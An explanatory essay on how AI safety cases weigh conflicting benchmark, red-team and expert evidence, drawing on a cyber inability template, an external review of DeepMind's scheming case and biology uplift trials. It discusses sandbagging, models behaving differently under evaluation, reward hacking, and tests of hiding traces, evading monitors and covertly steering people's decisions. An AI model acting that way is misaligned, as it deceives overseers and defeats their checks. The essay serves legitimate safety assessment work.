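# How AI safety cases justify the weight given to conflicting evidence from red teaming, benchmarks and experts

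## Safety cases and the three kinds of evidence they weigh

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated context of use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's formal introduction to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry; aviation, defence and autonomous vehicle makers adopted it later. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have tried to apply it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A developer typically writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. Someone independent then reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides.

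*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths. The scope sets the conditions under which the conclusion holds: who can use the model, through what interface, and with which safeguards running. The evidence consists of test results, reports and consultations, and the argument explains why that evidence shows that the system meets the objectives. The reviewer starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise.

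A safety case includes test results and an argument for why they make the risk acceptable. A developer could run every known test and publish all the scores without making that argument. The argument matters most when the evidence conflicts, for example when a benchmark suggests a dangerous capability, red-teamers fail to elicit it, and experts disagree. Someone then has to decide which result to believe and give reasons that another person can check.

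### The cyber inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most detailed published examples, and it covers cyberattacks. It uses an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it is not capable of causing the harm, even without safeguards. The template is written in a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world that a reader can accept or reject. An argument is the inference from narrower claims to a broader one, and evidence directly supports the narrowest claims.

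The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two subclaims support it, one about conventional attacks, which use techniques defenders already see and understand, and one about novel attacks, which would use methods nobody has met yet. By definition, these cover every possible attack. The argument separates them because a developer can test for conventional attacks in advance but can't write a test for an attack nobody has imagined. The subclaim about novel attacks therefore depends on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

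For conventional attacks, the developer starts with a risk model that specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert" (such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend) uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer can't test this on a live power grid, so it uses proxy tasks, which are concrete exercises on which performance should track the real ability. Here they are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver looks for a string of characters hidden inside a target system. With the model's help, the non-expert must not reach the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. The developer runs the tasks automatically, with a human guiding the model, or as a trial in which people attempt them with the model's help.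 The result at the bottom of the diagram might be that the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline on the discovery tasks.

Each step down adds an assumption. A poor score is evidence about the risk to the power grid only if the challenges resemble the real attack and the pass mark matches what real apprentices can do. The score also depends on capability elicitation, the testers' effort to get the model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues include these assumptions in the diagram as separate claims, most with their own evidence. They also record defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if unresolved, undermine a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. One is that a company under commercial pressure may choose tasks its model does badly on. Another is that a hostile state may train the model on a private database of software vulnerabilities and get better performance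 than the testers did.

A safety case can still hold when a defeater is unresolved. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case and lists its defeaters in a table. It treats an unresolved defeater as showing where the developer needs more evidence or argument. Many of the defeaters in the table would defeat an inability argument on its own, but they weaken this case less because it also relies on control mechanisms and other safeguards.

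One part of the template is dated. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that current models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose in a test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models have become more likely to recognise certain tasks as evaluations and to behave differently on them than in deployment. A developer can therefore no longer dismiss sandbagging with a brief statement, although this evidence doesn't prove that models underperform on purpose.

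Feakins and colleagues, who write from the older tradition of safety engineering, object to the structure because the subclaim about novel attacks goes straight to evidence, with no argument explaining why monitoring and emergency plans would make the claim true. The objection is fair, since an emergency plan limits how long a harm lasts but doesn't show that the harm will stay acceptable. Goemans and colleagues partly concede this, as one of their own defeaters is that harm from a novel attack could arrive faster than anyone can notice and respond. The template also treats every claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues leave the idea of attaching probabilities to later work.

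Few published documents follow this form completely. In 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff co-wrote the template, set out to produce sketches of safety cases because it thought full ones were not yet possible for models much more advanced than those of the time. Companies publish risk reports and system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and limitations. These often serve the same purpose as a safety case. A company that lists its test results and then announces a release has made an argument that the model is safe enough to release, even if the argument is unwritten and readers have to reconstruct it from the details provided. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that system cards often give little detail about how testers reached their results.

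### What benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every model, which makes results easy to repeat and to compare across models. But it only measures performance on those tasks, and researchers have done little to check whether that performance reflects the ability the benchmark is named for. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review by Bean and colleagues, who screened 46,114 articles and examined 445 articles on benchmarks in detail. About 27 percent of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever material is readily available, and many had unclear or contested definitions of what they were measuring. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, points out that hardly anyone has validated even the established benchmarks that a new one might be checked against.

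Benchmark scores can overstate or understate dangerous capabilities. They overstate the threat when the test tasks are shorter and tidier than real ones, or when the test questions have leaked into the training data. They understate it when testers put too little effort into elicitation or the model deliberately underperforms. Benchmarks also saturate: once many models score near the maximum, the scores no longer show whether the newest model is slightly or vastly more capable than the last.

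Safety benchmarks have a more predictable bias, towards too much reassurance about rare harms. If a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance that it answers *n* independent prompts without harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this formula to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand would still get a perfect result 59.4 percent of the time. At one in a hundred, the figure falls to 0.5 percent, so a perfect result is good evidence against common harms, and dismissing safety benchmarks altogether goes too far. The formula somewhat understates the chance of a perfect result, because many prompts in a real set are paraphrases of one another and so are not independent. Benchmarks also miss risks that their designers did not think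 to include, however many prompts they use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, lists coverage among their core weaknesses.

### What red teaming measures

Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or models, for harmful behaviour or safeguard failures. Red-teamers can adapt to the system they are testing, which lets them find worst cases that a fixed list of tests would miss. If they can repeatedly get a model to do something, the model is capable of it, no matter how many other attempts fail.

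A successful red-team attack can make a model seem more dangerous than it is, because the harmful instructions it produces may be wrong or already easy to find online. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, without checking whether a person could use it. Reports also rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could do with an ordinary web search.

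When a red team finds nothing, the result tends to overstate the model's safety. The model may be safe, or the team may have lacked skill, time or access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the team's composition and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools among the factors that affect the outcome. AISI concludes that a failed search counts only alongside an argument that the search was reliable, for example that the red team was capable and had good reason to try hard.

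Kaur suggests getting such an argument by running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability and recording how often it succeeds. If a team elicits the capability nine times in ten on the reference model, its failure to find it in the new model is some evidence that the capability is absent, provided the procedure does not report the capability just as often in safe models. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none report the success rate. Kaur also counts an expert's hundred prompts as one trial if each was shaped by the reply to the one before, because the prompts are not independent.

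Evaluators can have little time to test a model. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological capabilities, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before the public release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, states that 20 business days or more are often necessary. A one-line summary such as "we found nothing" doesn't show whether testing lasted four days or twenty.

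### What expert judgement measures

Expert judgement means the conclusions of qualified people, gathered by interview, survey, forecast or structured panel. It also covers questions that tests cannot settle, such as whether a real criminal would make the effort, how much the surrounding tools will improve in a year, and whether a proxy task represents the real task well.

Experts have often underestimated the pace of AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites, among several underestimates, a 2021 forecast that put most of its probability on scores of 44 to 57 percent by June 2022 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Experts may, however, overestimate the severity of AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 specialists rated risks over three rounds. It acknowledges that people who volunteer for such a survey may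 be more worried than their colleagues, and that risk specialists may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters, meaning that events they call 70 percent likely may happen more or less often than that. Experts' answers can also depend on how a question is worded and on any number they hear first, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists both effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

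Some experts have a stake in what they conclude. Company staff assess their own employer's product, and outside evaluators need the company's goodwill to get access. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies.

Double counting is easier to miss than a conflict of interest. In the cyber template, experts help to choose the risk models, vouch for the proxy tasks, and estimate how well a given attacker would do on them. If the same experts later read the scores and conclude that the model is harmless, their agreement with the benchmark adds little, because the benchmark already reflects their judgement.

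### How sound results can conflict

In an invented example, a developer wants to release a coding agent and has to argue that it will not raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level in attacks on water utilities. The agent solves 64 of 100 capture-the-flag challenges, while apprentices average 50. A red team acting as non-experts then spends three weeks using the agent to attack a full replica of a utility's network and never gets beyond the office computers. Five of ten security experts call the risk serious, and the other five do not.

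These findings could all be correct. The agent does well on the challenges because they are short and self-contained, but it loses track of the dozens of linked steps needed to break into the utility. The worried experts are considering the better tools that outsiders will build around the agent within a year, while their colleagues judged it as it is now. Together, the findings describe an agent that has most of the component skills and cannot yet combine them, but may soon be able to. Averaging the three into a verdict of "medium risk" would lose that information.

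Two terms from the US rule for weighing conflicting medical opinions in disability cases (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022) help in examining evidence like this. Supportability is how well a source's own data, method and explanation back its conclusion. Consistency is how well that conclusion agrees with the evidence from other sources. No AI rule appears to use the pair by name, so applying them to benchmarks, red teams and AI experts is an analogy.

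In the invented case, the red team's finding has high supportability if the logs show three weeks of competent attempts and the same people got through the replica with a stronger reference model. It has very little if the only surviving record is a sentence reporting that the testers found nothing. Its consistency is the same either way, because the benchmark results and the views of half the experts conflict with it. That disagreement is a reason to look harder at the red team's work, but it cannot show on its own which side is wrong. Agreement needs the same scrutiny, because if the five worried experts formed their view by reading the benchmark scores, their view and the scores count as only one piece of evidence for the danger.

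## Testing what each result supports

Before comparing a benchmark score with a red-team report, a developer has to work out what each one supports by itself. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act through robots, warns against pooling evidence without considering whether the items depend on one another, whether a single fault could have undermined several of them, and whether they hold within the same limits. If the benchmark tested last month's model without internet access and the red team tested this month's model with it, the two results describe different systems. In the terms borrowed from disability law, this step assesses supportability, which comes before consistency.

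### From a test result to a claim about risk

Safety engineers call the step that ties a piece of evidence to a claim "evidence incorporation". In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) describe it as a documented human judgement that the evidence persuasively shows the claim to be true. A safety case diagram may show this step only as a line between a test result and a claim. To justify the step, the developer has to establish exactly what the test showed, whether the test represents the capability in question, whether the result is robust, and whether it would hold in real use.

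It is easy to misstate what a test showed. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an analyst who reads a report that a system passed a certain number of random tests and concludes that the system is reliable. They split this into a fact taken from the report (the system passed *N* tests) and an inference from that fact to reliability, which depends on a statistical theory with its own assumptions. Separating out the fact shows that it is incomplete. Almost any system will eventually pass *N* tests if nobody counts the failures, so the claim has to be that the system passed *N* tests in a row and that nobody observed any other failure. Their later paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), describes the same split as a move from a claim about "something measured" to a claim about "something useful".

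The invented water-utility case from the previous section also contains a measured claim and an inference from it. The measured claim is that a particular group of testers, using one version of the coding agent and one set of tools, spent three weeks attacking one replica network and never got beyond the office computers. From this, the developer needs to infer that the agent won't raise a non-expert to apprentice level. Someone who distrusts the developer could still accept the measured claim after reading the logs, which would leave only the inference in dispute.

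The developer next has to argue that the test represents the capability, a property researchers call proxy validity. The replica network has to contain the obstacles that make a real utility hard to attack. Failure also has to come from a lack of the capability. If an agent could plan an attack but failed because it kept mishandling the test software, its failure wouldn't be evidence that it couldn't plan one.

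The next test is whether a result is robust. In a set of argument templates for autonomous systems written for Dstl, a British defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish what a piece of evidence is meant to show from whether it should be trusted. Trust can rest on competent people, good process and records that let a reader trace a result to its origin. Bloomfield and colleagues also point out that evidence about the evidence needs to be trustworthy, so the checking has no natural end. In practice a developer has to stop checking at some point, and a reviewer should be able to see where that point is.

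Evidence that looks solid can fail this check completely. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby consider a test oracle, the part of a testing setup that decides whether each outcome is correct. Engineers validated the oracle extensively, but against the previous version of the system. The requirements have since changed slightly, and the old validation gives no information about the changed ones. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that, without more knowledge of the oracle and the requirements, the validation doesn't support the claim at all. An AI developer has the same problem when it validates an automatic grader on one model's answers and then uses it to score the next model.

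The last part is transfer, or how far a test result holds in deployment. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, illustrate it with an expanded fragment of the cyber inability template. In their example, a company successfully tests its emergency procedure for taking a dangerous model offline. This supports the claim that the procedure will work, but only if the test was representative of real conditions, so Barrett and colleagues add that condition to the diagram as a separate claim. They then attach a defeater to the new claim, evidence that staff won't follow the procedure under pressure, which reduces the weight of the successful test.

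Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence, even if sound, supports the claim. Most doubts about transfer are undercutting, so rerunning the same test more carefully doesn't answer them.

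### DeepMind's scheming case and its reviewers

The most detailed public example of these checks on a real AI safety case concerns Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, and what follows relies on their account of the case.

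DeepMind first argues that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most capable humans and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Situational awareness covers knowing facts about language models and the setting in which the model runs, using those facts to get things done, and seeking out more of them. DeepMind then argues that the model lacks at least one of these abilities, which is enough to rule out severe harm from misalignment if such harm requires both.

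Five tests address stealth, including whether the model can hide the traces of a forbidden action, get prohibited content past an automated monitor, and steer a person's decision without them noticing. Eleven tests address situational awareness, mostly by checking whether the model notices and gets around restrictions in its computing environment. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the most demanding stealth tests and generally failed the awareness tests.

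The review team's six members each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intent of its main claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end. They worked mainly from published documents. Each member read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts before discussing it, so that the group would not settle too early on one person's objections.

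The six reviewers used the Assurance 2.0 method, in which an assessor checks whether the evidence and logic support the main claim, searches for defeaters, and then decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. They also set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's wish to believe that it was. Bloomfield, one of the six, co-invented the method, so the project is not an independent trial of it. That matters less for the criticisms, which anyone can check against DeepMind's paper.

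The reviewers found early on that DeepMind's safety case attached evidence directly to claims, with no evidence incorporation, which is a separate argument for why the evidence establishes the claim. For example, DeepMind cited its tests to support the claim that the test tasks reflect the stealth real scheming would require, but did not explain why the tests establish this. The reviewers had to judge for themselves how strongly each result supported its claim.

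### Why support weakens between the test and deployment

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the evidence was more to be expected if the claim was true than if it was false. They answered with one of five grades: strong, moderate or weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. They considered proxy validity, performance on the tests, and transfer, and reached these grades:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
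|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The claim that the model does poorly on the tests stays close to what DeepMind observed. The claim that it lacks the ability is one explanation of those observations, and the reviewers found several others. The tests might be too narrow, the model might have failed because it lacked an unrelated skill, or a deployed model might have tools that make up for what it lacked in the test. Any of these explanations would account for the same failures, so the failures give little reason to prefer one over another. Any doubt about the claim about performance also applies to the claim about ability, which can't be better supported without further evidence.

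The stealth tests differ a good deal in how much they rule out. The reviewers give most weight to the tests of hiding traces and evading an active monitor. The first requires a model to spot an opportunity, act on it, remove the evidence and avoid later detection. A model with the stealth of the best humans should do much better on both tests than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A test of strategic rule-breaking over a long task is less informative, because a model that plans badly would fail it even if it were very stealthy. Results on the test of steering people's decisions depend as much on the model's persuasiveness and how rushed the person is as on stealth. The models did rather well on this test, swaying decisions without detection 35 to 56 percent of the time, and the reviewers count the result as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

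Nine of the eleven awareness tests depend on the model realising the same thing, that the task is impossible unless it changes a configuration file, and the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model that understands its situation could still fail because it lacks persistence, uses tools clumsily or chooses not to act. The tests record only what the model did, so a failure does not show that the model was unaware.

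Whether test results transfer to deployment is a separate problem, because a company doesn't deploy a language model by itself. The reviewers' own description of a realistic internal deployment has eleven components, including memory, access to tools, the software that assembles prompts, safety monitors and human reviewers. They say DeepMind's tests examined only one, the language model. This is a little too harsh, since they also describe the awareness tests as running the model as an agent with access to files on a Linux system. But most of those tests lasted only one session, and a deployed system with a memory could build up awareness over many sessions. Its prompt could also describe the company's network, giving the model facts that the safety case assumes it would have to discover.

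A further concern is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. It affects tests of scheming more than most others, because a model that could scheme would have both the means and a motive to fail them. Sandbagging would then make the ability look absent when it was present. DeepMind acknowledges this possibility, but the reviewers say it offers no argument for ruling sandbagging out and no technique for detecting it. They therefore consider the results a lower bound on what the model can do. Harder tests of the same type would not remove the doubt, but evidence from another source might, such as an examination of the model's internal workings or stronger elicitation.

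None of this is evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme in deployment. The reviewers did not report rerunning the tests with fuller equipment or show that memory or tools would have changed the outcome. A grade of "weak confirmation" means that DeepMind's evidence raises confidence in the claim only slightly. The reviewers suggest that DeepMind either test the whole system it deploys or limit the claim to the model it tested. Limiting the claim would take less work, but it would leave decision-makers without an answer about the deployed system.

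### Checking expert judgement by reading it

Expert judgement needs to be checked for what it supports, just as a test score does, and the reviewers did this for the first half of DeepMind's argument. DeepMind states that a misaligned model would need at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm, and labels the supporting evidence "expert consensus". The reviewers read the cited papers to see what the experts had concluded.

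DeepMind cites two works for the claim that situational awareness is necessary. A 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra describes how a model might acquire unintended goals in training and then deceive its overseers by reasoning about its own circumstances. The reviewers accept that this supports the idea that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but it does not establish how much is needed or how to measure it. A paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) also treats awareness as an important enabler of deception, but it discusses other failures that require none. These include reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but causes unwanted behaviour elsewhere. The reviewers note that DeepMind's citation uses the point about deception and omits the failures that need no awareness.

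The case cites three more papers to illustrate disagreement about what level and type of awareness matters. Two mainly measure awareness and find that it grows with model size, but neither identifies a level at which it becomes dangerous. The third links a model's knowledge of itself to its ability to act on that knowledge, which is closer to what DeepMind needs, but it doesn't identify a threshold either. The reviewers conclude that the cited papers together support at most the claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety.

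The omission from the Ngo paper matters less for most of DeepMind's text, which is about scheming, because reward hacking isn't scheming. It is a problem for the main claim in DeepMind's diagram, that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", because that claim isn't restricted to scheming. The label "consensus" is harder to defend than the omission. A consensus is what most qualified people believe, and two papers that share an assumption can't establish that, particularly when the same case cites other work to show that experts disagree about the level required.

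The reviewers found even less evidence for a companion claim, that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind uses this claim to argue that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The stated evidence is "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short passage asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company. They give three counter-examples and describe two in detail, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. They mention the third, at the bank Société Générale, only briefly,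 as another failure that did not require the stealth of the most capable humans.

The two detailed examples show that ordinary controls can miss a single bad change, but they are not as decisive as the reviewers suggest. Both were accidents, so they provide little evidence of how well oversight stops someone who intends harm. Knight Capital's loss also falls below the $1 billion that the reviewers chose as their financial threshold for severe harm. DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harm as consequential enough to "significantly harm humanity", a standard that even the CrowdStrike failure might not meet. But DeepMind's safety case does not define severe harm, so readers cannot tell which examples count against it.

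### Why the reviewers withheld numbers

The reviewers made this comparison in words, although they could have used formulas called confirmation measures to publish a score for each claim. They gave three reasons. The probabilities the formulas need would have been highly subjective. The pieces of evidence overlapped, so nobody could treat them as independent. The main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to deployment, and more precise arithmetic would not have resolved them. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose method the reviewers were using, also advise against numerical values in most cases and find qualitative grades such as low, medium and high useful enough.

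The two team members who did the weighing reported that its outputs "were not directly useful". They valued the process because it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, and they recommend it to other reviewers who have the time. DeepMind can act on specific findings from the exercise, such as that nine awareness tests share one design, or that bad planning would also explain a failure attributed to a lack of stealth, but a rating of "weak" doesn't identify anything to fix. The rating also reflects the judgement of only two people, and a different pair might draw the line between weak and moderate elsewhere.

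### What DeepMind had already conceded

The reviewers list twenty defeaters against the logic of the case, and they mark ten as ones that DeepMind had already noted. DeepMind had written that its tests might be too hard or too specific to generalise, and that poor elicitation or sandbagging might explain the failures. It had described its human baselines as few and noisy, advised readers to treat them cautiously, and called some of its thresholds somewhat arbitrary. It had also warned that companies might, for economic reasons, oversee AI less strictly than they oversee staff.

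The two sides differ over what follows from such admissions. DeepMind regarded the defeaters as important but expected the case to hold in the near future, covering the model's immediate successors for up to four months. The reviewers object that DeepMind neither estimated the risk that the defeaters leave nor explained why that risk is acceptable. They are right that disclosing a doubt doesn't answer it. Still, the disclosure made their work much easier, and a company that expects criticism for each weakness it admits may admit fewer. The reviewers share this worry and say they tried to keep their criticism constructive for that reason.

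They also praise the case for its clearly presented argument, its thoughtful tests and DeepMind's decision to make those tests public. They find it unusually explicit about its structure and possible flaws compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. They add that an inability claim sensibly avoids the harder problem of proving that a model has the right goals. They think the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

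It remains unclear whether the case supported DeepMind's deployment decision or was a piece of research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case and reports that an experimental version of the model did not reach the company's alert threshold. A version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework published after both documents describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers could not tell from these sources which purpose the case had served, and they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was research, several of their complaints are weaker, including those about the missing hazard analysis and the vague description of where the model would run. The grades for the evidence stay the same either way, because the tests support the claim about deployment only weakly.

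## Finding out why results disagree

Once a developer knows what each result supports by itself, it can compare them, which is where consistency comes in. Two results conflict only if they can't both be true, and many that look opposed describe different things. A developer can find out by asking six questions in order:

1. Do the results bear on the same claim?
2. Do they concern the same model version, with the same tools, safeguards and elicitation effort?
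3. Do they concern the same users, for example novices or trained biologists?
4. In which direction is each result likely to be wrong?
5. Did the sources reach their results independently?
6. Has a newer model made one of the results out of date?

Checking first whether two results concern the same claim, system and users saves work, because if they don't, both can be correct and the developer doesn't have to choose between them. A developer that looks for bias first may dismiss a result that didn't conflict with the other one. Age comes last because an old result may still be right about the old model, and the only doubt is whether it holds for the new one.

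Results can be hard to compare when studies are designed differently. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out that studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse differ in who they count as a non-expert, which threats they cover, what they compare the model with, how they score the outcome and how large an effect they treat as important. Any of these differences could explain why one study finds an effect and another doesn't.

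### Biological misuse: benchmarks against a laboratory trial

For a couple of years, AI companies could argue that a model which failed a biology quiz was unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described that argument in January 2025, when models were already starting to do well on the quizzes. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties (Luca Righetti, METR, 2026). The leading models also match or exceed human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), which uses multi-step tasks combining biology and software. These high scores remove the old argument for safety, but they don't establish that the models are dangerous.

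In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus, without written protocols or human guidance. The preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain.

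The benchmarks and the trial are evidence for different claims. A benchmark score measures how well a model does on a structured task at a computer, while the trial measures what a novice can do by hand with the model's help. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model that scores well might not enable a novice to do the laboratory work. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

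A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), also tested novices, but only on computer-based tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also outperformed experts. Hong and colleagues pooled their tasks after the trial and estimated that people with AI succeeded at a typical task 1.42 times as often, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The two intervals don't overlap, but the results need not conflict, because Zhang, Knight and colleagues scored answers while Hong and colleagues scored finished laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

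A single study can also support one claim without confirming a related one. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, had non-experts write attack plans with a model or with public tools alone, and experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Plans written with the model sometimes earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material advantage over public tools only in the radiological domain. In biology, then, an expert-level rating did not come with a confirmed advantage for the people using the model. The researchers add that red teaming alone can't show whether non-experts in general would gain from a capability it finds.

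### Different models and different users

Developers' findings from 2026 look harder to reconcile with the trial. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. It also judges that Mythos 5 falls short of the company's threshold for replacing world-leading specialists, though less clearly than earlier models did.

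Anthropic tested a model about a year newer than those in the trial by Hong and colleagues, with very different participants. One of its exercises used five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and someone skilled at using language models. Most of the trial's participants were undergraduates with four hours of training in how to use AI. Both findings can be true. Anthropic observed that the model gave more help to users with more expertise, which fits the explanation Hong and colleagues offer for their result.

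The same company can reach different conclusions about two of its models without contradicting itself. Anthropic believes, with some uncertainty, that its less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons. Even a report on one model can combine results from different versions. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran its red teaming and uplift trials (which measure how much a model improves people's performance) on an earlier version without the usual safeguards, but ran some automated tests on the final model. It expects the two versions to have similar dangerous capabilities but did not compare them directly, so a gap between the red team's findings and the automated scores could come from the change of version.

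### Which way each result could be wrong

Hong's trial could easily have missed a real benefit. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, so more of them might have finished with more time. Poor use of the models may also have held them back, as 40 percent never uploaded an image. But the people who used AI most did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, which counts against the idea that heavier use alone would have helped.

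The trial was also easier than real life in some respects, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials and split the work into separate tasks. This probably raised success in both groups, with no obvious effect on the difference between them. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times more successful at this work, but weak evidence that the models gave no help.

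Anthropic's exercises are more likely to overstate the danger, because the teams only had to write plans, not carry them out. The expert red-teamers also graded the feasibility of their own scenarios. In the exercise that gave the strongest sign of danger, on protecting a crop from disease, two of three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams that included a specialist. This result is striking, but it comes from only six teams. All six had access to the model, so there was no comparison group, and the estimate that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI comes from the expert graders.

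### The conflicts that remain

Chance can't explain the disagreement between the trial's main result and the forecasts of it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to forecast that result before it came out. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the others were experts in biosecurity or virology. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 percent did. If the true success rate were 27 percent, a group the size of the AI group, which also had 77 people, would have four or fewer successes about once in a million trials.

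The forecasters were predicting the trial's outcome, so its result settles this conflict. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40 percent for the AI group, and superforecasters were closest at 16 percent, although the groups of forecasters were small and did not differ significantly. These errors are a reason to give less weight to experts' predictions of how much AI helps novices, but they don't cast doubt on what virologists know about viruses.

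Of the 65 forecasters who returned for a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A small change is reasonable because the trial tested only one route to such an outbreak.

Another conflict, between two studies of non-experts working at computers, is still unresolved. Zhang and colleagues found a clear benefit from AI in biology, but Gupta and colleagues did not. The models may have differed in ability, or AI may help more with self-contained problems than with a complete plan. Researchers would have to test the same model in both study designs to find out.

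The trial's age leaves a larger gap. Righetti, one of its senior authors, notes that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. No published randomized laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models. Parry's forecasters expected a 2026 repeat to find a median success rate of 7 percent with AI, but their first forecasts are a reason not to rely heavily on that number.

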